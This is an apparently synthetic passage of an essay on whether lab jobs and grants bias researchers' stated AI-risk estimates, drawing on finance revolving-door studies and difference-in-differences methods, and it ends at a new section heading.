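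That finding could again reflect ability, so Kempf (2019), in a later account of *The Job Rating Game*, compared each analyst with the same analyst at other times, which removes fixed differences in ability. An analyst's prospects could change when banks' demand for staff jumped, or when colleagues left who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. Such departures help to predict whether the analyst will leave too. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%.

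This is the most direct evidence that the hope of a job can improve an overseer's work. It relies on the assumption that the changes affected analysts only through their job prospects. A colleague's departure could also bring more work or a better chance of promotion. However, the two methods gave similar results, and they are unlikely to have the same flaw.

Kempf also found evidence of favours. Generous ratings did not improve an analyst's overall chance of a bank job, but generous ratings of one bank's deals improved the chance of a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, an earlier draft reported that departing analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's. However, few analysts could have done such favours, because only 14 of the 66 who joined a prestigious bank had rated its products during that year.

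Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left to join firms they rated. To measure inflated ratings, they used a difference-in-differences comparison with other agencies' ratings as the benchmark. Suppose two agencies give the same grades to firms A and B, and an analyst who covers both firms at the first agency will soon join A. During the analyst's last months, the first agency grades A one step higher than the second agency does, while the two still agree about B. The higher grade looks like a favour, because good news about A should have reached both agencies, and an analyst who had become more optimistic in general would have raised B as well.

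Cornaggia and colleagues found that departing analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they left, but found no sign that they inflated the ratings of other firms. Market-based measures indicated that the analysts' ratings of their future employers were also less informative about credit quality. This is evidence against the explanation that the analysts rated these firms higher because they were close to them and knew more about them, since better knowledge should have made the ratings more informative.

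Stock analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy, show a similar pattern. Lourie (2019), in *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, examined analysts' last year of work before a company they covered hired them. Compared with other analysts, they were more optimistic about that company in their profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations, and more pessimistic about the other companies they covered. Lourie thinks the analysts were probably trying to win favour but does not rule out innocent explanations. An analyst who sincerely comes to admire one company above its rivals will write kinder reports about it and may well apply for a job there.

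### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree mostly because they include different decisions. Kempf points out that studies tend to find favouritism when they look only at people who dealt directly with their future employer. Kempf cites the work on credit and stock analysts, as well as Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Studies that include everyone who moves to the industry, such as the one on SEC lawyers, tend to find that the prospect of a job makes people stricter or more accurate.

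Both sets of findings can be true. An ambitious analyst may work hard on a hundred ratings to build a reputation, but skew two of them as a favour to a friend. A study of those two would find corruption even though the work was good on average. The agency could not use either finding alone to decide whether to close the revolving door, because closing it would remove the favours but also some of the effort.

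Many people who go through the revolving door never get the chance to judge a future employer. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) examined 495 people who moved this way to large US companies and found that only 128 had stayed in the sector where they previously worked. In AI, however, a few frontier labs employ many of the field's specialists, and most people who write about AI risk have said something about at least one of those labs. Opportunities for targeted favours are therefore more common in AI than they were at Moody's.

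Targeted favours are another reason to code each type of claim separately. Someone who wants to join Anthropic could keep estimating a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe while criticising the company's safety record less. An applicant for a grant to study AI-assisted biological weapons could become more alarmed about those weapons but not about anything else.

### Evidence from bank regulators

Research on bank regulators covers far more people, but in less detail. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for US banking regulators. They measured strictness by the number of severe actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks hired regulators as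 a reward for leniency.

Lucca and colleagues rightly call this evidence "admittedly naïve". Intense enforcement also makes banks want staff who understand the rules, so a bank might hire a lenient regulator during a strict year. The paper cites more detailed work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that state regulators who had given banks harsher ratings were more likely to leave for the private sector, which fits the same conclusion.

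Lucca and colleagues prefer an explanation they call regulatory schooling. It is related to the human capital hypothesis but less flattering to regulators, who gain from complicated rules if they can later sell their knowledge of them. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities could have a similar interest, because elaborate testing requirements would increase demand for their skills at labs, at nonprofits and in government, regardless of how dangerous the models proved to be. This bias would favor elaborate testing rather than alarm or reassurance, so a study that looked only for those two would miss it.

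Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happened after financial firms hired former regulators. Of the 994 firms in their sample, 31% had at least one board member or senior executive with experience at a regulator, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific share-price swings were about 7.5% smaller than average. Firms also borrowed less relative to their assets. Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines or fewer public actions in the two years before or after the hire. They conclude only that any exchange of favours is not flagrant, because they could not see what regulators did in private.

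These studies measured the firm before and after the move, rather than the person who moved. They also suggest that the firm's plans caused the change. When bank chief executives gained regulatory experience because other banks elected them to the board of a regional Federal Reserve Bank, their own banks did not become safer. Firms that wanted to reduce their risks, perhaps under pressure from regulators, may have hired former regulators to help. Likewise, a lab that hires a well-known critic might already have decided to spend more on safety. If the critic then speaks more favorably of the lab, it may be because the lab's conduct has improved.

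deHaan and colleagues also looked at movement in the opposite direction, from private practice into the SEC. If a past employer leaves a lasting sympathy, lawyers from defence firms should be softer prosecutors. In a smaller sample of 195 observations, each pairing one lawyer with one case, 141 involved lawyers who had come from private law firms, and these lawyers were no softer than the others. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a former lab employee who joins a government institute that tests models. The SEC result is mild evidence against assuming that such a person still favours the lab. But a lawyer who leaves a firm usually has no further claim on its profits, while a former lab employee may own shares worth more than any future salary.

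*Revolving Rating Analysts and Ratings of Mortgage-Backed and Asset-Backed Securities* found that issuers that employed more former rating analysts were more likely to receive inflated ratings on their new securities. The former analysts might have known how to design securities that scored well, or their old colleagues might have trusted them too much. Either would be a problem for a study that uses people who stayed in their jobs as its comparison group. If a researcher's move to a lab makes friends still at the university less critical of that lab, subtracting the friends' change from the researcher's would hide part of the move's effect.

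### Three designs and what they require

The studies use three designs, which differ in when they measure conduct. The table gives an example of each and the closest equivalent for AI.

| When conduct is measured | Example from finance | What the comparison relies on | Equivalent for AI risk claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a move | Ratings that analysts gave their future employers | Other agencies rated the same firms | Statements about a lab or a risk while the speaker hoped for a job or grant |
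| Before and after a move | Share-price swings at firms that hired former regulators | The same measure existed on both sides of the hire | One person's risk claims under two employers or funders |
| When the value of moving changes | Accuracy at Moody's when banks wanted more staff | The analysts did not cause the change | Claims by likely recruits or applicants when labs hire more or a funder closes a programme |

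A rating analyst who joins a bank stops publishing ratings, and an SEC lawyer who joins a defence firm starts arguing for the other side, so almost all the studies of individuals stop at the day of departure. AI researchers, by contrast, often keep giving opinions about the same risks after they change jobs, so it is at least possible to compare their views before and after the move.

In other respects the AI data are poorer, because many AI researchers have given a numerical risk estimate only once or twice. That makes them more like the lawyers in the SEC study than the analysts in Kempf's. Kempf's sample had about 100 Moody's ratings per analyst, so a few careless ratings hardly mattered. The SEC study had about two observations per lawyer, and roughly 60% of the lawyers appeared in only one case, so its within-person comparison was left with only 15 people.

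Researchers could get more data by scoring ordinary text, such as posts, interviews and essays. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang used a language model adapted to legal text to look for correlations between career moves and regulatory behaviour. Their sample covers 1,338 top US federal regulators from 2000 to 2022. Applied to AI, this method would produce thousands of scored statements instead of a few dozen numerical estimates. But a language model may recognise a well-known person's words even with the name removed.

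Analysts also use a common scale, but AI risk claims don't have one because they refer to different outcomes and time horizons. Surveys that asked the same people the same questions every year would largely solve this problem.

Another strength of the finance studies is that they could compare an analyst's judgment with other people's judgments of the same case. A rival rating agency had no reason to favor a firm just because one of Moody's analysts was about to join it. Everyone who estimates the chance of human extinction from AI also judges the same case, but all of these judges may have an interest of their own. A panel of AI experts would include lab employees, grantees and people who hope to become one or the other, and each choice of panel would give a different benchmark.

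Safety tests of particular models would provide a better benchmark. Suppose several outside groups test the same models from four labs, and one tester later joins one of those labs. Researchers could compare that tester's verdicts with those of the other groups, as Cornaggia and colleagues compared agencies. If the tester had become more generous only toward the future employer's models, that would be good evidence of a favour. This comparison requires published verdicts from named individuals, but test reports often give only an organisation's name or a long list of contributors.

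The hardest part of the finance studies to replace in a study of AI risk views is the later outcome that shows who was accurate. Because Moody's corrected its ratings and some of the securities lost money, Kempf could show that banks rewarded accuracy. Kempf notes that nobody knows the right level of harshness for lawyers and regulators, so a study of them cannot easily tell skill from bias. Estimates of extinction risk have the same problem. If labs tend to hire people who give low estimates, they may be rewarding either bias or good judgement.

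Some narrower claims about AI can be checked against outcomes, such as a forecast that models will pass a certain test by 2027 or that outsiders will break a new safeguard within a month. A study could use these claims to test whether labs and funders choose accurate forecasters, or whether labs merely choose reassuring ones and funders alarmed ones. The answer might not apply to forecasts of catastrophe, since someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of extinction.

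### Anticipation of a lab job or a grant

The finance studies give good reason to look for changes before a move. Analysts favoured their future employers while they still worked for the overseer, often in the last year. Lucca and colleagues mention an older study by Cohen of the commissioners who regulate American broadcasting and telecommunications. Commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more often in its favour during their final year in office. (deHaan and colleagues note an objection by Dal Bó, that it is hard to separate the effect of the revolving door in that study from the commissioners' party politics.)

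A before-and-after comparison can understate how much researchers' stated views change with a job move if they begin to shift in anticipation of it. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, lowers the figure to 14% while applying to a frontier lab, and says 10% after starting work there. The total fall is 0.81 in log-odds, but a study that starts from the last statement before the move would record only the fall from 14% to 10%, which is 0.38.

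The hope of a job can also reverse the sign of the measured effect. Another applicant believes the risk is 20% throughout, but says 10% until the contract is signed and then feels safe enough to say 20% again. Comparing the statements before and after signing shows a rise of 0.81 in log-odds, which could be misread as the lab's money making the researcher more alarmed, when the researcher had only been understating the risk to get the job.

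Grants can produce the opposite pattern. An applicant who believes the risk is 10% may say 20% to impress a funder and return to 10% when the money arrives, so the grant seems to have lowered the applicant's estimate. If the grant needs renewal every year, the applicant has a reason to keep saying 20%, and the comparison shows no change. Lab employees rarely have to reapply for their jobs, so anticipation may last longer among grantees, though lab employees may hope for promotion or more shares.

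Starting a study two or three years before the move and dating each claim helps readers see whether the change began before the new job. But a longer period also includes more of the other reasons people change their minds, and some people may have hoped for such a job from the start. The Moody's analysts who left for investment banks had spent an average of only 3.5 years at the agency. Some may have joined it as a route into banking, in which case they already wanted to leave when they made their first ratings. Similarly, a student who enters AI safety in order to work at a lab, or because grants are plentiful, has no earlier opinion on the subject formed without that incentive.

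Some of the lawyers who stayed at the SEC may also have wanted a job at a defence firm and failed to get one. If ambition had softened stayers and leavers equally, comparing them would have shown no difference, even though the revolving door had weakened enforcement across the agency. The same problem would arise if most academics who write about AI hoped for lab jobs and only a few got them. Finding no difference between future lab employees and other academics would then be weak evidence that the prospect of lab money has no influence.

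Unsuccessful applicants could help with this problem. They hoped for the money but never received it, so if their earlier claims differed from those of similar people who never applied, that would point to anticipation. A change of tone soon after the rejection would strengthen the case, though it might only reflect resentment. Labs and funders know who applied but seldom publish the names, so the study would need their cooperation, and an organisation that feared the result would have a reason to refuse.

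Without such lists, the most practical test is the one Lourie used on stock analysts. Researchers could collect each person's statements about several labs and check whether the person became more favorable to the future employer and more critical of its rivals in the year before the move. For grants, they could check whether a future grantee became more alarmed about the risks the funder pays people to study, but not about other risks. News that affects the whole field should not produce either pattern.

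Sincere conviction could also lead researchers to express views that suit a future employer or funder. A researcher who concludes that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals will probably praise it, criticise them and apply to work there. Someone who becomes convinced that AI could help terrorists make a virus will seek money from a funder who agrees. Cornaggia and colleagues could separate conviction from flattery by checking whether the favourable ratings were still informative. For AI, that check works only for statements that somebody can verify, such as whether a lab published the test results it had promised, or whether a model gave the dangerous help that a grant applicant described. If future employees err in the lab's favour more often than other researchers do, or future grantees more often err by exaggerating the danger, their statements are less reliable, even though admiration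 or worry may still be part of the reason.

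## Why people who move differ from people who stay

How likely researchers are to move depends partly on whether their views on AI risk differ from their colleagues' or are already changing. Economists call this selection. Comparing the same person's views before and after a move removes fixed differences between people, but it doesn't account for views that were already changing, which might have kept changing, or changed back, without the new job.

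### The event-study regression

Economists look for such changes with an event-study regression, which extends the before-and-after comparison to several dates on each side of the move. For risk claims it could take this form:

*y*ᵢₜ = *a*ᵢ + *r*ₜ + Σₖ *b*ₖ*D*ₖᵢₜ + *e*ᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is the claim that person *i* makes in year *t*, in log-odds. As in the simpler before-and-after equation, *a*ᵢ (the person effect) is what stays fixed about the person, *r*ₜ (the calendar-time effect) is what shifts everyone's claims in year *t*, and *e*ᵢₜ is noise. The letter *k* counts years from the move, so *k* = −2 is two years before it and *k* = 1 is the year after. *D*ₖᵢₜ equals 1 if year *t* is *k* years from person *i*'s move and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for stayers. The coefficient *b*ₖ is the gap between movers and stayers *k* years from the move, minus the same gap in the year before the move.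 Σₖ sums these terms over every *k* except −1, the baseline.

People who join labs, leave them, gain grants or lose grants each need their own set of coefficients.

The regression can separate *r* from *b* only if some people stay or if people move at different times. If everyone in the sample joined a lab in 2023, nobody could separate the effect of a second year at the lab from the effect of the news in 2024.

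The central assumption is still parallel trends, meaning that without the move, movers would have changed as stayers did. The method also assumes that movers do not change in anticipation of the move. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of these methods, notes that the usual notation already rules out anticipation, but the finance studies found signs of it. Parallel trends could also fail in at least three ways.

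### When changing views cause the move

Suppose a lab hires a researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The estimate stays at 10% for years, rises to 30% in the year before the researcher resigns, and remains at 30% afterward. Colleagues who stay at the lab say 10% throughout.

The exit appears to raise the researcher's claim by 20 percentage points if we compare the claim at hiring with the claim after the exit, but it appears to have no effect if we compare the month before the exit with the month after. The table shows what the event-study coefficients would be with two baselines.

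| Time relative to exit | Estimate | Coefficient if the baseline is one month before | Coefficient if the baseline is one year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 10% | −1.35 | 0 |
| One year before | 10% | −1.35 | 0 |
| Six months before | 20% | −0.54 | +0.81 |
| One month before | 30% | 0 | +1.35 |
| One month after | 30% | 0 | +1.35 |
| One year after | 30% | 0 | +1.35 |

Both columns describe the same history, and we cannot determine from the regression which baseline to use. If frightening test results raised the researcher's estimate and prompted the resignation, the exit had no effect on the estimate, so the correct effect is zero. But perhaps the researcher had believed 30% all along, decided to leave for family reasons, and then stopped caring what the boss thought. In that case, the coming exit caused the whole rise in the estimate the researcher stated publicly.

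We can't choose between these explanations without knowing when the researcher decided to leave, and outsiders rarely know that. The same problem arises if someone's risk estimate goes from 10% to 30% in the year before they receive a philanthropic grant. A critic who calls the grantee's increase opportunistic but the resigning employee's sincere needs evidence other than timing, because the timing is the same in both cases.

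### Moving at an extreme

People's stated views fluctuate around their usual level, and people may be most likely to move when their views are far from it. Suppose a lab researcher who usually puts AI risk at 20% has a frightening month, raises the estimate to 40%, and resigns. A year later the fright has worn off and the estimate is back at 20%. It has fallen by 0.98 in log-odds since just before the exit, although leaving the lab had no effect on it. Anyone who thinks that labs profit from alarm could mistake the fall for evidence for that view.

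Statisticians call this drift regression to the mean. Someone who joins a lab in an unusually relaxed mood will also tend to sound more alarmed later, and someone who wins a safety grant after applying in an unusually worried mood will tend to sound calmer. In all three cases the drift is in the opposite direction to the change that critics of the money expect, so it could hide a real tendency for lab salaries to reassure researchers or for grants to alarm them.

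Several statements from before the move would show a person's usual level of concern about AI risk, and a brief spike just before the move would be a reason for caution. With only one earlier statement, we cannot tell a passing mood from a settled opinion.

The closest documented pattern is in how much researchers publish, not in their opinions. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used nearly the same regression to compare computer scientists who moved to six large technology firms with others who moved to tenure-track university jobs. Before the move, those who would join the firms were increasing their output faster, especially in AI. Five years after the move, their annual publications had fallen by about 57% relative to the other group.

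Miserocchi and colleagues warn that this figure could overstate the effect of the job if people had published more than usual to attract recruiters, since some of the fall would then have happened anyway. It could also understate the effect, if they would otherwise have kept publishing more each year. A study of risk claims would have the same uncertainty, with fewer observations per person.

### News that changes everyone's views at once

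In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that its timelines had shortened only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This means, roughly, AI that a company would rather keep than the best human researchers working without AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

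The biggest reason was a report from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

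The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. He attributed much of the change to AI's progress in mathematics and also cited METR. Neither Patel nor the forecasters said they had changed their views because of a new job or funder. These forecasts concern when powerful AI will arrive, not how likely a catastrophe is, but they show how far news can move stated views in three months.

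Someone who changed jobs that autumn, or their critics, could easily have mistaken the effect of the news for the effect of the job. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board in September, among the people who responded to the METR report with new predictions, including a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Anyone who simply compared Christiano's claims from August and November would attribute to the board seat any change the report had caused.

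The calendar-time effect removes the influence of news that shifts everyone's views equally. Each effect must cover a short period, because a single effect for all of 2026 would not separate August from November. But a study that uses months instead of years will have few claims in each period.

News also affects people differently. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation Patel published on 27 November, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. People who have seen much of the same evidence can therefore still disagree, though these figures don't show how far each man had changed his view. If people who join labs react to technical progress more strongly than people who stay at universities, subtracting the stayers' change removes only part of the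 movers' reaction, and the study will count the rest as an effect of the job.

People can also get the same news at different times. METR spent three months inside Anthropic before publishing, and some employees could see the acceleration before outsiders could. If an employee became alarmed in August and a university researcher in November, both may have responded to the same facts, but in September it would look as if the job had changed the employee's views.

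### Choosing the comparison group

The most common remedy is to match each mover with stayers who looked similar before the move. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021), the closest existing study in AI, followed 60,701 AI researchers, of whom 4,751 switched from academia to industry. It first used a Cox model to estimate how each trait raises or lowers the chance that someone who has not yet left will leave next. It then matched the switchers with similar researchers who stayed, and assigned the stayers an artificial moving date so that both groups could be compared before and after.

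The switchers' citation rank rose by about 5 points after the move, then fell by about 0.7 points a year, which would erase the gain in roughly seven years. A one-year before-and-after comparison would have shown only the gain, so a study of risk claims also needs to follow people for several years.

Jurowetzki and colleagues measured citations, not opinions, so their results don't show whether a lab job changes what people say about risk. Their regression also used one indicator for all switchers instead of a separate effect for each person. The indicator removes the average difference between switchers and stayers, but if calmer or more productive people appear in the data for more years, some of their individual differences can remain in the estimate.

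Later work suggests that selection into industry is very strong. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), a follow-up, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and that their work tended to become less novel and less influential afterwards. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 model based on nearly seven million papers, in which researchers about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A study comparing lab recruits with academics in general would therefore largely compare young, highly cited researchers with their older colleagues, who may react differently to the same news.

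Matching on age and citations would reduce that problem, but databases of papers do not record whether someone had just argued with a manager or read an alarming test result. Matching on a single earlier risk claim can create a false effect. Suppose lab recruits usually put the risk at 10% and university researchers usually put it at 40%. If we match a recruit and a university researcher who both say 20%, the recruit is more worried than usual and the university researcher is less worried than usual. A year later both have returned to their usual views, and the recruit's estimate appears to have fallen by 1.79 in log-odds relative to the university researcher's, although the job had no effect. Matching on the average of several earlier claims makes this mistake less likely.

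A study can also compare movers with other movers. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and pay. They compared academics who left for industry with academics of the same field, age and year who moved to another university job. Both groups had left an employer, so a willingness to leave could not by itself explain a difference between them. Three years later, the researchers who went to industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than the comparison group, obtaining 530% more patents and earning 63% more.

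To study claims about AI risk, this design would compare a professor who joins Anthropic with one who joins another university. It would control for the general effects of changing jobs, such as new colleagues and less time to write, but not for the reasons one professor chose Anthropic and the other did not.

Akcigit and colleagues point out that people who leave academia partly disappear from publication data just when their careers become most interesting. They avoided this problem by using employment records, which include people whether or not they publish. No similar record exists for opinions, so a study that took its risk claims from academic papers would lose track of many researchers after they joined labs.

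A better comparison would use events that push people toward industry for reasons unrelated to their views on AI risk. Acceptance at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference that publishes its referee scores and rejected papers, may be one such event. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 authors who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and reweighted the rejected authors to resemble the accepted ones in paper ratings, demographics and job history. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large firms by 4.4 percentage points.

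Chance plays a large part in decisions about borderline papers, so comparing what accepted and rejected authors later said about AI risk would come much closer to a natural experiment than comparing people who chose different jobs. A funder's narrowly accepted and rejected applications would allow a similar comparison. But acceptance did not cause most of these authors to move. If joining a firm lowered risk estimates by 0.46 in log-odds, acceptance would lower the average by only about 0.02, far too little to detect without a huge sample. Acceptance could also change someone's view of AI directly. The six firms include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

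### Testing for trends before the move

The coefficients for the years before the move are a check on the comparison group. They should be close to zero if movers and stayers were changing in parallel. If future lab recruits were already becoming calmer two years before they joined, a further fall in concern afterwards is weak evidence that the lab changed their views. Akcigit and colleagues found no sign of different trends before the move, whereas Miserocchi and colleagues, using other data and another comparison group, found that future industry recruits were already pulling ahead of the comparison group.

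*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* warns that passing this test is weak evidence in a small sample. Suppose 20 future lab recruits are becoming calmer than stayers by 0.1 in log-odds each year, for reasons unrelated to the job. Noise typically shifts one person's claim by about 0.5 from one year to the next, so the average change for 20 people has a standard error of about 0.11. A test based on two successive years before the move would detect the trend only about one time in seven. But over three years the trend adds up to −0.3, which would show up in a conventional test as a significant effect of the job about three times in four. Claims from many earlier years would make the test stronger, but many researchers had said nothing public about AI risk before they moved.

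Parallel trends in the past also don't guarantee parallel trends later, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. For example, a single shocking event can change someone's views and make them resign in the same week, leaving no earlier trend to find.

### Early and later movers

A researcher who joined a lab in 2023 may have more in common with one who joined in 2025 than with one who never joined. Until 2025, the later recruit can therefore serve as a comparison for the earlier one. Because both chose a lab, this removes much of the difference between people who want such a job and people who don't. But the later recruit may have wanted the job for years and softened their claims to get it, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of joining. Early recruits may also have joined for different reasons than later ones, since a lab with 50 staff and no product attracts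 different people from one about to go public.

Comparing people who move at different dates also has a well-known statistical problem. To gain precision, researchers often replace the yearly coefficients with a single coefficient for all the years after a move. *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) shows that this coefficient is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups and two periods. Some of those comparisons treat people who have already moved as stayers, so the coefficient has a causal meaning only if trends are parallel and the effect of a move stays constant over time.

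To see what can go wrong, suppose a lab job lowers a person's risk estimate by 0.2 in log-odds every year, starting in the year they join, and nothing else changes. Alice joins in 2023 and Bob in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change from the 2023–24 average to the 2025–26 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
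| Bob minus Alice | | | | | +0.1 |

Using Alice as the stand-in for a stayer makes it appear that joining the lab made Bob *more* alarmed, although it made both of them calmer. The calculation subtracted Alice's change from Bob's, but Alice was still changing because of her own move.

This fault matters in practice. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) found that, for US minimum-wage increases, about 20% of the weight in the pooled estimate came from comparisons with states that had already raised their wages. The average effect was −0.006 in those comparisons and +0.006 in comparisons with states that had not raised them. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018) shows that the pooled coefficient is most likely to give negative weight to groups that have been treated for many periods. In a study of labs, these would be the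 earliest recruits, whose views a lab has had the longest time to change. Using yearly coefficients again helps, but does not fully solve the problem if people who joined in different years responded differently.

*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2018) provides the standard correction. It groups movers by the year they first moved. For each group and each later year, it takes the group's change since just before the move and subtracts the change among people who have not yet moved or never do. It then averages the results. In the example, Bob is a valid comparison for Alice in 2023 and 2024, which gives the correct effects of −0.2 and −0.4. From 2025 onwards, both need a comparison with someone who has not joined a lab.

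The correction still assumes parallel trends, at least among people with similar recorded traits, so it doesn't address selection. It also splits a small sample into smaller groups. Thirty lab recruits spread evenly over ten years would leave three in each yearly group.

### Whether joining and leaving have opposite effects

If a lab salary makes people sound calmer, their stated risk estimates should fall when they join a lab and rise when they leave. An engineer who grows steadily more worried throughout a career would give higher estimates after both moves. Checking both directions therefore helps separate the effect of a job from a long-term trend.

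However, selection can also produce opposite changes, since people may join a lab because they have become less worried and leave because they have become more worried. The explanations differ in when the change happens.

| Explanation | Before joining | After joining | Before leaving | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's money makes people calmer | No change | Falls | No change | Rises |
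| Changing views cause the moves | Falls | No change | Rises | No change |
| People move at an extreme and drift back | Falls | Rises | Rises | Falls |

The entries describe movers' risk estimates relative to stayers'. For grants, the directions are reversed but the timing is the same. If the money changes people's views, the change should appear after a grant begins or ends, whereas if changing views lead people to seek or give up a grant, the change should appear before.

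Anticipation makes the table harder to interpret, because a person who sounds calmer in order to get a lab job shows the same fall in risk estimates before joining as a person who is sincerely calmer. Some effects of a job may also outlast it, so a lab may have lowered a person's estimates even if they stay low after the person leaves. Former employees may keep their shares and their friends, and they still know what they learned about unreleased models.

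Studying people who both join and leave a lab also requires a different statistical method. Callaway and Sant'Anna's correction assumes that a move is permanent. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) extends the approach to treatments that can rise and fall and whose earlier values can still affect the outcome. For someone who spends three years at a lab and then takes a philanthropic grant, it would compare the whole sequence with the record of someone who started in the same position and has not yet moved. Few researchers have made both moves and stated their estimates at every stage.

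## Joining a frontier lab or founding a company

If a study overcame these problems and found that researchers' views move toward their employer's after they join a frontier lab, money could be one explanation. New employees may also come to agree with their colleagues, justify a choice they have already made, or learn something that outsiders don't know.

People at a frontier lab may be more worried about AI risk than the researchers who join them. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave a ten-year estimate from Evan Hubinger, who was then working at Anthropic. A university researcher who joined Hubinger's team with an estimate of 3% and moved toward Hubinger's would sound more alarmed.

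### Four explanations and what they predict

If money changes researchers' views, the change can begin as soon as they hope for a job at a company, and it should mainly affect claims that could lose the company business. Colleagues' influence takes longer because people absorb it from daily conversation, but it can extend to subjects with no commercial value, such as whether AI systems can suffer.

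People also dislike thinking that they have made a serious mistake, so accepting a job gives them a motive to believe that the employer does good and that someone with their worries can work there in good conscience. The wish to justify the choice need not lower their estimate of the risk. It could even raise it, because someone can justify joining a lab by saying that the danger is so great that careful people must work there.

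If researchers change their views because they learned something, the change should come when they get the information and affect only the claims it bears on. Outsiders who see the same evidence later should shift their views in the same direction.

| Explanation | When the change appears | Claims most affected | After the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | From the first hope of a job, and more as the stakes rise | Those that could cost the company business | Fades once the person has sold any shares |
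| Agreement with colleagues | Gradually, over months of contact | Whatever colleagues discuss and mostly agree on | Drifts toward the next set of colleagues |
| Justifying the choice | On accepting the offer | Whether the employer does good, and whether to work there | May reverse, because the person now has leaving to justify |
| Learning | When the information arrives | Those the information bears on | Lasts until newer information replaces it |

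Several of these predictions coincide. Financial interest and justification can both begin before the first day at work. Agreement and learning both build up afterwards and are hard to separate, because colleagues usually explain what the private evidence means. A former employee who keeps their shares may also keep a view that suits shareholders, which would look like lasting knowledge.

The same explanations apply to someone who becomes more worried about AI risk after joining a nonprofit funded by worried donors. The new employee may have heard better arguments there, or may want to fit in.

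### Selection, discussion and rationalisation

In an online forum discussion, a commenter who was considering a job at Anthropic predicted that if others found their views surprisingly similar to Anthropic's a year after joining, this would be mostly due to selection and discussion with other staff. The commenter thought such discussion was broadly good, but that the selfish wish to keep the income would be a harmful influence. They accepted that most people are susceptible to it, but expected their own history of independence to protect them enough.

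Selection can explain why a new employee agrees with the company on the first day, but not why they change their mind later, unless their views were already shifting before they took the job. The argument therefore relies mainly on discussion to explain later changes.

Another participant replied that people who think they are special and can resist groupthink are often wrong. Discussion can also spread the influence of money, because colleagues whose opinions it has changed may persuade someone who would have resisted it directly. Suppose that money alone would lower each employee's risk estimate by two percentage points, and that each employee also shifts by half of the average shift among colleagues. Everyone's estimate ends up four points lower, since 2 + ½ × 4 = 4. The employees could truthfully say that half of the change came from talking to colleagues, even though no one's estimate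 would have changed without the money. If grants alone raised estimates at a nonprofit by two points, the same process would raise them by four in total.

The participant also described a newer route of influence, in which lab staff increasingly delegate their thinking to AI models and may pass on a model's opinions as their own.

The charge of rationalisation also came up in a separate forum debate about whether people who fear AI should take jobs making it more capable. One participant, who reported having been a whistleblower at News Corp, warned that people who join a lab to advance their careers will find reasons to stay, because actions change attitudes faster than the reverse. The participant expected more converts than whistleblowers. An opponent answered that several OpenAI employees had already exposed bad behaviour, and that the good done by one whistleblower outweighs the harm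 done by several converts.

That answer defends the decision to join, but it doesn't dispute that people convert. To measure conversion, we would need to know how many people were worried when they joined a lab and how many of them still said they were worried some years later. Neither side offered such a count. The opinions of long-serving staff aren't enough, because if the most worried people resign, the remaining staff will be less worried than the original group even if nobody changes their mind. To distinguish conversion from departure, a study would have to keep following people after they resign.

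### Joe Carlsmith's record before Anthropic

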